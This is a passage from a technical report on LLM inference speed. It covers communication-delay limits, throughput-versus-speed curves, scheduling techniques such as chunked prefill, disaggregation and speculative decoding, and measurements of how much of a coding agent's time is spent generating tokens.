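An operator can also increase speed by dividing the model among more chips. Each chip then holds and reads a smaller part of the weights, and all the chips read at the same time. Epoch AI, citing a 2022 analysis by Jacob Steinhardt, notes that without other limits, an operator could keep quadrupling the speed for each doubling of the cost per token indefinitely.

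Ege Erdil's 2025 model for Epoch AI explains why operators can't do this. It divides the time for each step into four parts: arithmetic, reading and writing memory, sending data between chips, and fixed delays that don't depend on the amount of data. Arithmetic and memory reads can overlap, so the model counts only the longer of the two, then adds communication time and fixed delays. It then searches through batch sizes and ways of dividing the work to find the fastest setup at each cost.

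The fixed delays matter because the chips have to keep exchanging results. When each chip holds part of a layer's weights, it can compute only part of that layer's output. The chips have to combine these parts before the next calculation can start. A simplified version of Erdil's model, for a dense model with short contexts and batches below the critical size, is

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 µs × (√GPUs − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (GPUs × bandwidth per GPU)

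The 2 µs (microseconds) is the delay per exchange, because data passes from one GPU to another twice and each pass adds one microsecond. The square root appears because each exchange involves only about √GPUs chips when the weights are split efficiently.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four exchanges in each, and 140 GB of weights at two bytes per parameter. On H100s, the formula gives:

| GPUs | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second per user |
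|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 104 | 0.4 ms | 5.9 ms | 159 |

Going from 8 GPUs to 26 makes the model faster. Beyond that, exchanging data between GPUs adds more time than the extra GPUs save, and with 104 GPUs the model is almost as slow as with 8. The maximum speed on this hardware is about 235 tokens per second, however much the operator spends, unless they change how the model generates tokens or shorten the delays.

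Real delays are longer than the simplified version assumes. According to Epoch AI, exchanging a single byte takes at least 30 microseconds with one of NVIDIA's standard protocols. At that rate, the 320 exchanges per token would take 9.6 milliseconds and limit the speed to 104 tokens per second even if everything else were instant. Erdil's full model uses a faster protocol with a base delay of 6.8 microseconds and gives a maximum of 152 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, with its weights compressed to one byte per parameter. For the V100, two GPU generations older than the H100, the maximum is 105.

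In the simplified model, the time per token at the best number of GPUs is roughly proportional to the cube root of the time one GPU would need to read all the weights. Doubling the memory bandwidth therefore raises the top speed by only about 26%. This time per token is also proportional to the number of layers raised to the power of two thirds. In the dense models that Erdil considers, the number of layers grows with about the fourth root of the parameter count. Together, the two effects make top speed fall with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast.

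Both rules fit the available data fairly well. Google's best times for its PaLM models in 2022 were 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. Applied to the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Groq's SRAM chips had 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, so the cube-root rule predicts that they would be 2.9 times as fast. In 2024 Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the fastest NVIDIA-based one. Erdil cautions that the simplified model leaves out several things that happen to cancel out, so the rules fit the data better than the theory justifies.

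The simplified model implies that the highest possible speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest service, but the range in practice is much wider. The model leaves out the time needed to send the data in each exchange, and the amount of data grows with every user in the batch. To limit that data, a fast service has to run batches below the critical size, which spreads the weight reads over fewer users and raises the cost per token.

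Erdil's model uses the H100 and 2024 price data, which are now old, but fixed delays still limit newer machines. Shan and colleagues calculated that one user of GLM-5, an open Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, needs about 21 GB of weight reads per token when the weights are compressed to four bits. A memory bandwidth of 64 TB/s would allow 3,047 tokens per second. With 8,000-token inputs, the fastest conventional software in their data reached 181 tokens per second, on NVIDIA's newer GB300 system. They attribute the gap to delays in starting and coordinating thousands of small programs on the GPU for every token. They add that memory bandwidth has risen two- to threefold with each GPU generation, but the delay before data starts to arrive hasn't improved. SRAM chips and software such as TileRT aim to reduce these delays.

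### How steep the measured curves are

InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' open benchmark, runs the same models on many kinds of chip and records throughput at different per-user speeds. In one configuration from August 2026, raising per-user speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut throughput per GPU about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200. Shan and colleagues report these figures without naming the model or the GPU, so the figures show how steep the trade-off can be but can't be used to price a particular service.

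The step-time formula helps to explain the steepness. If reading is the only limit, it rearranges to

throughput = (memory bandwidth ÷ KV bytes per user) × (1 − per-user speed ÷ maximum speed)

The maximum speed is what a single user with almost no context would get. For the example server with 70 GB of weights, it is 914 tokens per second, and raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second would reduce throughput by only 26%. If a fixed delay added 2.5 milliseconds to every step, the maximum would fall to 278 tokens per second, and the same increase in speed would reduce throughput by 93%. The loss therefore grows sharply as a service approaches its machine's maximum speed. With the same delay, running at 130 tokens per second instead of 260 would limit the loss to about 41%.

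The fixed delay also makes batching more attractive at small batch sizes, because all users share it. With 10,000-token contexts and the extra 2.5 milliseconds, going from one user to 64 raises throughput 34-fold and cuts each user's speed by less than half. InferenceX curves may not follow this formula closely, since the benchmark uses different arrangements of chips at different speeds, but the formula shows why the throughput gained for a given loss of speed varies along a curve.

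The best hardware also depends on how fast each user is served. In *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), each GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs, produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 when each user got 60 tokens per second. At 130 tokens per second, it had almost no advantage and cost more per token. Batches at that speed were small enough to fit on eight linked GPUs, so linking 72 helped little.

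Most of these tests used short, fixed inputs. The newer AgentX benchmark replays recorded Claude Code sessions, including their long contexts and bursts of sub-agents, and machines often can't reach the highest per-user speeds on them. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, based on July 2026 hardware costs, compares machines at 200 tokens per second per user. With 8,000-token inputs, DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches that speed for $1.41 per million tokens on the B300, $2.10 on the GB300 rack and $5.92 on the GB200 rack. In the AgentX sessions, none of the four systems with results for the model can reach it.

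The same is true of Kimi K3 on the three systems with results, despite its linear attention. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which they believe are similar in size. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, does reach 200 tokens per second in AgentX on three NVIDIA systems. But it is much smaller, it also uses a fixed-size memory in some layers, and its version of the test cuts contexts off at 262,000 tokens. So the server software and GPUs of summer 2026 could not run the largest open models for an agent with a long context at even four times the standard speed of GPT-6 Astra.

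Newer hardware will move these limits. NVIDIA has published a preview in which its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack achieves up to 30 times the AgentX throughput per megawatt of the GB300 rack. Multiples like this depend heavily on the per-user speed the seller chooses for the comparison. Suppose one machine can generate at most 278 tokens per second per user and another 400, and both have the same throughput at very low speeds. At 50 tokens per second per user, the second machine produces only 7% more, but at 270 it produces 11 times as much, because the first has almost reached its limit.

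## Scheduling methods that improve both speed and throughput

The step-time formula describes a batch in which every request is already decoding. On a real server, new requests keep arriving with prompts to process, and the scheduler must decide when and on which machine to run each prefill, and which request goes first. Bad choices slow responses without raising throughput, so better scheduling can ease the trade-off between speed and throughput on the same hardware. Decoding also leaves much of the hardware's arithmetic capacity unused, and some methods use it.

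### Chunked prefill

A prefill can take much longer than a decode step. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for Falcon-180B on eight A100 GPUs. A 4,000-token prompt took about 1,150 milliseconds to prefill, and a decode step for 32 users took about 200 milliseconds. If the machine runs such a prefill in one piece, all 32 users wait more than a second for their next token. The paper calls this a generation stall. In one of its tests with long prompts, stalls in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, lasted several seconds.

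Older software avoided stalls by finishing the whole batch before starting any new prefill, which left slots empty. Orca and early versions of vLLM started each prefill as soon as they had room, which kept the batch full but interrupted every request already in it. Running the prefill and the decodes in the same step doesn't help much, because the step then lasts as long as the prefill. Combining them lengthened the time between tokens by up to 28.3 times.

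Chunked prefill cuts the prompt into pieces and adds one piece to each decode step. A decode step spends most of its time fetching weights, so the processor has time to apply the same weights to several hundred prompt tokens. The operator sets a token budget, which is the most tokens one step may process. The scheduler first allots one token to each decoding request, then continues any unfinished prefill, and admits new requests only if some of the budget remains. With 32 users decoding, a budget of 512 tokens leaves 480 for prefill. Prefill for the 8,000-token contract request would take 17 steps, during which each of the 32 users would receive 17 tokens.

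In an example from a conference talk by Agrawal and colleagues, a decode step for Mistral-7B takes 8 milliseconds on one A100. A complete prefill raises the wait for the next token to 24 milliseconds, while a chunk of the prefill raises it to 9.

Smaller chunks keep steps short but make the prefill less efficient. For the model Yi-34B, 512-token chunks increased prefill time by up to about 25%, while 2,048-token chunks added almost nothing. Chunking therefore delays the new request's first token somewhat, but shortens the waits between tokens for the other requests. With long scientific articles as prompts, it cut the 99th-percentile time between tokens from 1.38 seconds to 0.17, while the median time to first token rose from 3.78 seconds to 3.90. With shorter chat prompts, the time between tokens fell from 0.68 seconds to 0.14, while the time to first token rose from 0.53 seconds to 0.76.

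Agrawal and colleagues also measured how many requests per second each system could handle while keeping the time between tokens under a limit. Their system, Sarathi-Serve, handled up to 2.6 times as many as vLLM for Mistral-7B, 3.7 times as many for Yi-34B and 5.6 times as many for Falcon-180B. The gain was smaller when the limit was looser. With a limit of one second, Sarathi-Serve handled 1.65 times as many requests for Yi-34B.

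Chunking is now common enough that it can distort comparisons between serving programs. In *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) compared older versions of vLLM and its rival SGLang on one small GPU. SGLang sustained 1.94 requests per second and vLLM 1.40. Only SGLang chunked long prompts by default on that GPU, and turning chunking on in vLLM removed 78% of the gap, which people usually credit to SGLang's cache. Newer versions of vLLM chunk by default wherever they can.

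Their test also shows that the time to first token can be very misleading on an overloaded server. After the change, the two programs' throughput differed by less than 5%, but vLLM's median time to first token was still 12.3 times as long. Requests were arriving slightly faster than vLLM could finish them, so the queue kept growing, and a longer test would have produced a larger ratio.

*Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) adjusts the chunk size to the traffic by giving each decoding request a deadline for its next token. At every step, the scheduler predicts how long different chunk sizes would take and picks the largest that meets the earliest deadline. If no requests are decoding, it uses a large chunk to finish the prefill sooner. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) splits the prefill of mixture-of-experts models by layers instead of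 by tokens. This should suit these models because each chunk of a prompt needs most of the experts, so splitting by tokens makes the machine read them again for every chunk.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Even with chunking, prefill and decode compete for time in every step. Disaggregation puts them on separate machines. A prefill machine processes the prompt, produces the first token and sends the KV cache to a decode machine, which generates the rest.

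Engineers usually judge this arrangement by goodput, which counts only the requests that meet the latency limits. In CNCF's agent tests, two settings had similar throughput, at 6.20 and 6.11 requests per second, but their 95th-percentile times per output token were 682 and 902 milliseconds. With a 700-millisecond limit, at least 95% of requests would pass under the first setting, but fewer would under the second.

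Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DistServe*, defined goodput per GPU as the highest request rate at which a set share of requests, typically 90%, meet the limits on both time to first token and time per output token. They served a 13-billion-parameter model on A100 GPUs, with 512-token prompts and 64-token answers. One GPU doing both prefill and decoding handled 1.6 requests per second, while a GPU doing only prefill handled 5.6 and one doing only decoding handled 10. Two prefill GPUs can therefore keep one decode GPU fully supplied, and the three together serve 10 requests per second. That is 3.3 per GPU, about twice the goodput of a GPU doing both stages.

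In larger tests, DistServe handled up to 7.4 times as many requests as existing systems. The most informative comparison is with DeepSpeed-MII, which already used chunked prefill. DistServe handled 1.6 to 7.4 times as many requests as DeepSpeed-MII for chat, 1.6 times as many for code completion and 1.8 times as many for summarising. The models accepted at most 2,048 tokens, far fewer than a typical agent's context contains today.

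Moving the cache usually takes little time. The contract's 2.6-gigabyte cache would cross a hypothetical 50-gigabyte-per-second link in about 52 milliseconds. In *Splitwise*, another early system of this kind, Patel, Choukse and colleagues found that the transfer took less than about 0.8% of total request time on average. The prefill machine can also send each layer's cache while it works on the next layer.

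A larger problem is keeping both groups of machines busy. In *Beyond the Buzz*, Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2025) simulated hundreds of thousands of arrangements for NVIDIA. Disaggregation helped most with large models and with traffic that had long inputs and short outputs. The best ratio of prefill to decode GPUs depended on the target speed. For DeepSeek-R1, a ratio of 3.5 worked well at the slowest setting but poorly at faster ones, while a ratio of 0.5 worked well at fast speeds but badly at slow ones. Faster decoding uses smaller batches, so it needs more decode GPUs for the same traffic.

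Separating prefill from decode makes performance worse for some kinds of traffic. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulated eight models on specialised AI chips. When inputs were no longer than outputs, separation reduced throughput for every model. When inputs were much longer, it raised throughput for seven of the eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell to 0.95 times its throughput in the shared arrangement. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested models that write long chains of reasoning, with one machine for each stage. The prefill machine was mostly idle, and users got worse service than when both machines handled both stages.

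Agents may need less prefill than their long inputs suggest. Deep Research had 52 input tokens for each output token, but about 80% of that input came from the cache, which leaves roughly ten tokens to prefill for each one generated. In later turns, a session may add only a short message or tool result to a long context that a decode machine already holds. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) lets the decode machine prefill that addition itself, which avoids sending the cache across the network again.

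Sources disagree about how widely operators use disaggregation. Hao AI Lab (2025), the group behind DistServe, says almost every production-grade serving framework runs on it, after little adoption in 2024. The lab attributes the change to businesses that needed predictable latency and to larger models that had to run on hundreds of GPUs. In one test, SGLang's developers ran DeepSeek-R1 with 24 H100s for prefill and 72 for decode. Meta's engineers reported in a PyTorch post that disaggregated vLLM improved both time to first token and time per token over the company's previous system. However, Mitra and colleagues wrote in the 2026 version of their paper that large-scale deployment "remains limited" because the systems are complex to configure. Both accounts can be true, since a framework may support disaggregation long before most of its users adopt it.

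Disaggregation also makes it easier to sell the same model at several speeds. SemiAnalysis describes a setup in which one group of vLLM prefill machines supplies two groups of decode machines, an ordinary one with large batches and a fast one running TileRT. Requests that need speed go to the fast group, and the operator can move GPUs between groups as demand changes. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai already use TileRT's decode software for their fast services. Prefill and decode can also run on different kinds of chip, as in Cerebras' disaggregated deployment.

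### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding can produce several tokens from one run of the large model. A small draft model, which needs much less compute, generates the next few tokens one after another. The large model then checks them all in a single run. It can check them in parallel because the candidate text already exists, as a prompt does during prefill. The software keeps the draft tokens that come before the first rejection and adds one token from the large model, so every run produces at least one token.

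Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, designed the check so that the output follows the large model's probabilities. The software keeps a token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the draft model's. For example, if the draft model gave a token 60% and the large model gave it 45%, the software keeps it 75% of the time. After a rejection, the software picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the draft model did.

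If the large model accepts each guess with probability *a*, and the draft model makes *k* guesses, then

expected tokens per step = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 5, the expected number of tokens is 3.69. Drafting also takes time, so if each guess takes a fraction *c* of the time of a large-model run, the speedup is the expected number of tokens divided by 1 + *kc*. With *c* = 0.05, the speedup falls from 3.69 to 2.95.

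A draft model's speed can matter more than its accuracy. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of the method in vLLM. The small draft model used with Llama 3 70B took about 12.5% as long per run as Llama itself, while the one used with the much smaller Qwen3-8B took about 37.5% as long as Qwen. Making three guesses therefore added 38% to the time for each step with Llama and 113% with Qwen. On school maths problems, Qwen accepted 81% of the guesses and Llama 75%, but Qwen gained much less speed.

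Many systems now work without a separate draft model. EAGLE adds a small prediction layer to the large model, and multi-token prediction trains such layers with the model from the start. The formula still applies, as *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) shows for multi-token prediction, but it assumes that every guess is equally likely to be accepted. In Liu and colleagues' test of GLM-4.5-Air on science questions, acceptance fell from 92% for the first guess to 68% for the second and 38% for the third. Another method, which needs even less computation, copies phrases that already appear in the text. It does poorly on most tasks but well on code editing, where much of the output repeats the input. When the overlap was high, its speedup was up to twice that of EAGLE.

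The gain shrinks at large batches because checking the guesses uses up the spare arithmetic capacity. With five guesses, the large model processes six positions per request to produce 3.69 tokens, which takes 1.63 times the usual arithmetic per token. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time while the processor is waiting for memory. But at six positions per request, an H100 reaches its critical batch size of 295 with only 49 requests. Once arithmetic is the limit, throughput would fall to about 61% of that of ordinary decoding. Even with a single guess per step, it would reach only 90%, since the model processes two positions for every 1.8 tokens.

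Measurements show the same decline, though the point at which speculation stops helping varies a lot. For Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE's speedup fell from 1.73 times with one request to 1.21 times with 128. With one request, a variant that checked a tree of 21 guesses did better than one that checked a chain of three, but by a batch size of 64 the tree was slower than ordinary decoding on every task. *AgentSpec* (2026) measured a speedup of more than 2.5 times for a coding agent running alone, but speculation slowed the system down when the maximum batch size exceeded 32. *JS²* (2026) found that speculation kept helping at larger batch sizes on an A100 than on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, and that at high enough loads even one guess per step slowed decoding.

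Long contexts can reverse this pattern. The large model reads a request's cache once per step, however many guesses it checks, so speculation can spread each cache read over several tokens, which batching cannot do. On the example server with 100,000-token contexts, the throughput ceiling of 1,950 tokens per second would rise to about 7,200 at 3.69 tokens per step, ignoring arithmetic and drafting time. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) partly confirmed that memory remains the bottleneck at large batches when contexts are long. Llama 3.1 8B gained more from speculation at large batches than at small ones, while the much larger Llama 4 Maverick gained less. Studies with short prompts may therefore understate the benefit for agents.

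Batch size also depends on how fast requests arrive, so an operator can't simply choose it. Kong (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, estimates it with Little's law, by which the average number of requests in progress equals their arrival rate times the average time each one takes. If ten requests arrive per second and each takes four seconds, the average batch is 40. At twice the arrival rate the batch would at least double, so a setting that works in light traffic may slow the service down when traffic is heavy.

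The newest methods use more hardware to go faster. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) has the draft model prepare its next guesses while the large model is still checking the previous ones. The method was almost five times as fast as ordinary decoding on average, and 30% faster than the best existing speculative methods. It improved throughput as well as latency, with the largest gains at small batches.

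### Urgent and patient requests on one machine

Many servers handle requests in order of arrival, so a long summarising job can delay a chat message that would have taken a second. *EWSJF* (2026) addresses this by learning from the traffic how to group and order requests. *ProServe* (2025) argues that giving urgent requests their own machines wastes capacity when demand shifts, because one group of machines can be idle while the other is overloaded. On a shared machine, less urgent requests fill the slots that urgent ones leave empty. If an urgent request arrives when the batch is full, the scheduler can pause a less urgent one. The machine must then keep the paused request's cache in memory or discard it and recompute it later, so frequent pauses waste memory or computation. A similar choice arises when a session is waiting for a tool, and some schedulers keep its cache until the tool finishes.

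The order of the queue can matter even when all requests are equally urgent. SGLang first admits the request with the most text already in the cache. In Anwar and Keshvadi's test, when both programs chunked prompts and had equal throughput, vLLM's 95th-percentile time to first token was 2.4 to 6.4 times as long as SGLang's. They think this ordering is the most likely cause but did not isolate it. Such a rule can make requests with little cached text wait longer, and *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving* (2026) looks for rules that balance throughput, latency and fairness. *PackServe* (2026) applies latency limits when a cluster decides which machine gets each request.

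Giving a request priority shortens its wait for a slot, but all requests in a batch generate tokens at the same rate. To give urgent users faster output, the scheduler has to leave others out of some steps. On the example server with 64 users and 10,000-token contexts, everyone normally gets 229 tokens per second. If half the users are patient and join only every other step, the urgent half gets about 282 tokens per second and the patient half 141. Total throughput drops by 8%, because fewer users share the weight reads in half the steps.

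### Which methods move the whole curve

A scheduling method improves both speed and throughput if it lets the same hardware produce more tokens at every per-user speed. Chunked prefill comes closest, since almost every server has to process new prompts while it decodes, but it makes the wait for the first token somewhat longer when the server isn't busy. Disaggregation raises throughput at a given per-user speed for large models with long inputs, provided that the operator keeps adjusting the ratio of prefill to decode machines, but lowers it for models that mostly generate text.

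Speculative decoding mainly improves the fast end of the curve, where batches are small. Epoch AI calculated that with an 80% acceptance rate, Llama 3 70B would run 66% faster at the same cost per token, and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast. At the slow end, speculative decoding can reduce throughput, so an operator would switch it off there. It therefore makes fast service cheaper relative to slow service. Priority scheduling mostly moves users to different points on the same curve, and it raises throughput only by filling slots that would otherwise be empty.

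Many of the curves measured in 2026 already include these gains, so the gains are no reason to expect much flatter ones. The fastest conventional result for GLM-5 with 8,000-token inputs, 181 tokens per second, used multi-token prediction. But software could still improve. In SemiAnalysis' test, TileRT reached 340 tokens per second on eight older B200 GPUs by running the whole model as one continuous program instead of thousands of small ones. It processed about 160 tokens per second per GPU, counting both input and output. A GB300 system with conventional software processed about 240 while giving each user 154 tokens per second. TileRT was thus 2.2 times as fast with a third less throughput, whereas on the conventional curve a tenfold gain in speed reduced throughput thirtyfold. However, TileRT could serve only one request at a time on each machine, so it adds a point at the fast end of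 the curve but doesn't change the rest.

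## How much of an agent's time is spent generating tokens

How much a fast service speeds up an agent depends on the share of each turn spent generating tokens. The two measurements quoted earlier seem to contradict each other, since tools took 54–73% of the running time in one and the model took 71–98% in the other. Larger studies from mid-2026 help to reconcile them by showing that agents differ in the tools they use, and that the split between model and tool time is very different in a typical turn than across all turns combined.

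### Typical turns and long ones

The largest study, *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), analysed 761 million model calls from 13.5 million sessions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in the first week of June 2026. The model took 85.4% of the time and tools took 4.7%, apparently excluding time spent waiting for the user. The median model call lasted 5.3 seconds. The median tool call lasted 0.17 seconds, because the agent mostly opens files and searches code.

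*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found a different result in 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions that 43 developers recorded during their daily work. Across all turns, tools took 59.8% of the time and the model 41.0%, with a little overlap. But the median turn had 28.8 seconds of model time, while the median tool time was 0.3 seconds. The roughly 4% of tool calls that lasted more than a minute made up 85% of all tool time. Most turns were therefore spent almost entirely waiting for the model, but a few turns with very slow commands took up most of the total time.

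The Copilot data show the same pattern. The average tool call lasted 16.7 seconds, a hundred times the median, and the average turn had 7.6 tool calls and lasted 396 seconds. If the tools ran one at a time, they took about 127 seconds of the average turn, or 32%. The headline figure of 4.7% is far lower, probably because it weights short and long sessions equally.

Judging by the typical turn, a developer would nearly always notice faster generation. A company adding up hours needs the total instead, and in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, removing all model time would make the turns only about 1.7 times as fast overall.

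The tool time in the logs includes subagent runs and questions to the user. A subagent is a second agent, with its own model calls, that does part of the first agent's work, and its whole run is logged as one tool call. Faster generation would shorten that run, so the tool share somewhat understates how much time faster generation could save.

Time between turns, when the agent waits for the person's next message, made up 92.3% of session time in the Claude Code and Codex data, partly because developers left sessions open for hours or days. Capping each wait at one hour lowers the share to 64.3%. In Copilot sessions with more than one turn, the median share was 80.1%. These figures are a poor guide to the value of speed, because a session left open overnight delays nobody. But a person actively working with an agent also needs time to read and think. The median turn took 38 seconds, and the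 median wait for the next message was 84 seconds. At those values, even an instant agent would let the person complete only about 45% more rounds per hour.

### Why controlled tests disagree

The 71–98% figure comes from benchmarks, where no user interrupts. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, on a server with two H100s. Tools took only 2–4% of the time on a set of data-analysis questions. On GAIA, whose questions often require web searches, tools took up to 28.7%. The models were also fairly slow, which increases their share of the total time. In the runs for which the paper lists speeds, they generated at most about 34 tokens per second for each request.

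*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* measured ten kinds of agent in the same way. In five of them, tools and other software took at least as much time as the model. An agent that operates a desktop computer spent over 70% of its time in the simulated desktop, and one that does machine-learning research spent 90% of its time running experiments. Claude Code varied by task, spending up to 90% of its time in the model on some categories of request and up to 84% in tools on others.

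The share of time spent generating tokens also depends on the model's speed. A research agent took 14.0 hours to get through its tasks when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the writing and summarising at 21 tokens per second, and 10.0 hours when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did it at 51 tokens per second. The model's share of the time fell from 49% to 38%. Generating tokens 2.4 times as fast made the whole job 1.4 times as fast, though the two models did not write exactly the same amount.

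Batching increases the share of an agent's time spent generating tokens. When the same researchers raised the batch size for the desktop agent from one to four, the time per output token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds, and the model replaced the desktop as the main cause of delay. The measured share therefore depends partly on how the operator balances speed against throughput. Running more sessions on each machine makes agents wait longer for the model, so they could gain more from a faster one.

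### Why token counts mislead

In the four Microsoft 365 applications that Arya and colleagues studied, output made up less than 2% of all tokens. Generation speed still matters because decode produces those tokens one at a time, while prefill processes input tokens in parallel and the cache removes most of that work.

The median Copilot call had 68,000 input tokens, of which about 63,000 came from the cache, and 247 output tokens. On a machine that prefills 10,000 tokens per second and decodes 54, the 5,000 uncached input tokens would take half a second and the output would take 4.6 seconds. Generating the output would therefore take 90% of the time, although output makes up only 0.4% of the call's tokens.

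Measurements are consistent with this arithmetic. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, decode took 91.0–98.6% of model time as long as the cache stayed in memory. There were on average 54 to 560 input tokens per output token, depending on the model and benchmark, but only 1.5 to 7.3 when counting just the input that was new since the previous call.

If the machine has discarded the cache, the example call needs 6.8 seconds of prefill, which is longer than its decoding takes. On a busy server, losing caches can also slow decoding. When the number of agents running at once rose from 15 to 20 in one of these tests, their caches no longer fitted in memory, and the share of input that came from the cache fell from 99% to 17%. Prefill grew only from 4.4% to 8.4% of each request's time, but generation slowed from 30 tokens per second to 17 because the extra prefills competed with the decoding of all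 the running requests. In that situation, an operator could speed up generation by keeping the caches, without buying faster chips.

### Short calls and long reasoning

Zhu and colleagues estimated that Codex took a median of 3.1 seconds to produce the first token of each call and then generated 61.3 tokens per second. At that speed, the median call's 184 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, take 3.0 seconds to generate. About half of a typical call therefore passes before the first token arrives.

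The table applies those figures to calls of different lengths and assumes that the wait for the first token stays at 3.1 seconds.

| Codex call | Output tokens | Duration at 61.3 tokens per second | Duration at 750 tokens per second | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 184 | 6.1 s | 3.3 s | 1.8 |
| Average | 415 | 9.9 s | 3.7 s | 2.7 |
| 90th percentile | 939 | 18.4 s | 4.4 s | 4.2 |
| 99th percentile | 3,508 | 60.3 s | 7.8 s | 7.8 |

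Most model calls in an agent's loop produce short outputs because the model stops generating each time it needs a tool. Often the output is little more than the name of a file to open. Zhu and colleagues had expected reasoning models to produce longer outputs, but tool calls split up their reasoning too.

The average turn had 8.7 model calls, each with a 3.1-second wait for the first token, so the agent spent 27 of its 102 seconds of model time waiting. The other 75 seconds or so went to decoding, which is about 29% of the average turn's 4.3 minutes. This estimate is rough because it applies the Codex wait to Claude Code as well, but it suggests that instant decoding alone would make the recorded work about 1.4 times as fast.

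Users don't see most of the reasoning, so the length of the visible text is a poor measure of how long a model spent generating tokens. Reasoning made up 41% of Codex's output tokens. In the benchmark tests with reasoning turned on, it made up 46–68% of Gemma's output and 29–41% of Qwen's. The Copilot median of 247 output tokens excludes reasoning, so the real median must be higher.

Reasoning can still shorten a task. On a data-analytics benchmark, Gemma averaged 18 rounds of tool use with reasoning and 109 without it. When it didn't reason, 95% of its edits failed, and it kept repeating failed edits. A fast service reduces the time spent on reasoning, so an agent can avoid such loops without making its user wait as long.

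Agents also write at length when they summarise a context that has become too long. In the production coding agent covered by *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, a summary averaged 5,000 output tokens and took 156 seconds. In Copilot, such a summary took up a median of 22% of the turn in which it happened. At 750 tokens per second, 5,000 tokens would take under seven seconds, so very fast decoding would nearly eliminate the time a long coding session spends on summaries.

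### What OpenAI had to change for Codex-Spark

The launch of GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras hardware in February 2026 was an early test of what happens to an agent when decoding takes almost no time. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes how OpenAI prepared for it. Earlier flagship models had run at about 65 tokens per second, and the target for Spark was more than 1,000.

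At 65 tokens per second, a model takes 3.8 seconds to generate a 250-token call. If the surrounding software added half a second, that would be 12% of the total time, and few users would notice it. At 1,000 tokens per second, generation takes a quarter of a second, and the same half second would be two thirds of the total.

Much of OpenAI's overhead came from repeated work. Its servers treated every call in an agent's loop as a new request, so each time they checked the whole conversation, converted it into tokens and ran safety classifiers on it, even when only one short tool result was new. Ordinary processors did this work before the request reached the chips that run the model.

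Starting in November 2025, engineers kept already converted tokens in memory, removed some of the network steps between internal services and made some safety classifiers faster. These changes improved the time to first token by close to 45%, but the overhead was still too large for Spark.

They then replaced separate requests with a WebSocket, a connection that stays open for the whole loop. The server keeps the state of the previous response in memory, so the agent's software sends only what is new. Some safety checks also process only the new part, and tasks such as billing run during the next call. Yu and Nathan report that agent loops became 40% faster from end to end, although this was the upper end of the range for the early customers who tested it.

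OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) puts the savings at 80% of the overhead for each exchange between the user's computer and the server, 30% of the overhead per token and 50% of the time to first token. If the 3.1-second wait for Codex were halved, the median call in the table would take 1.8 seconds at 750 tokens per second, and the speedup would rise from 1.8 to 3.4. OpenAI planned to use the open connection for all its models, so customers on ordinary hardware gained from this work too. Comparing Spark with an older Codex setup would wrongly credit these savings to the fast chips.

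OpenAI's charts of how quickly Spark completes coding benchmarks also need careful reading, because the durations are estimates that add up generation, prefill, tool time and network overhead. Spark also makes small edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks, which probably saves tool time as well as tokens. Nine days after the launch, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI announced a further increase to over 1,200 tokens per second, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Going from 1,000 to 1,200 tokens per second saves about 40 milliseconds on a 250-token call.

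### Timing a faster frontier model

Cerebras has published two timings of GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode. One uses Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. According to Er, Sol Ultrafast answered them all in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. If the questions ran one after another, Sol averaged 16 seconds per question and Fable averaged 113.

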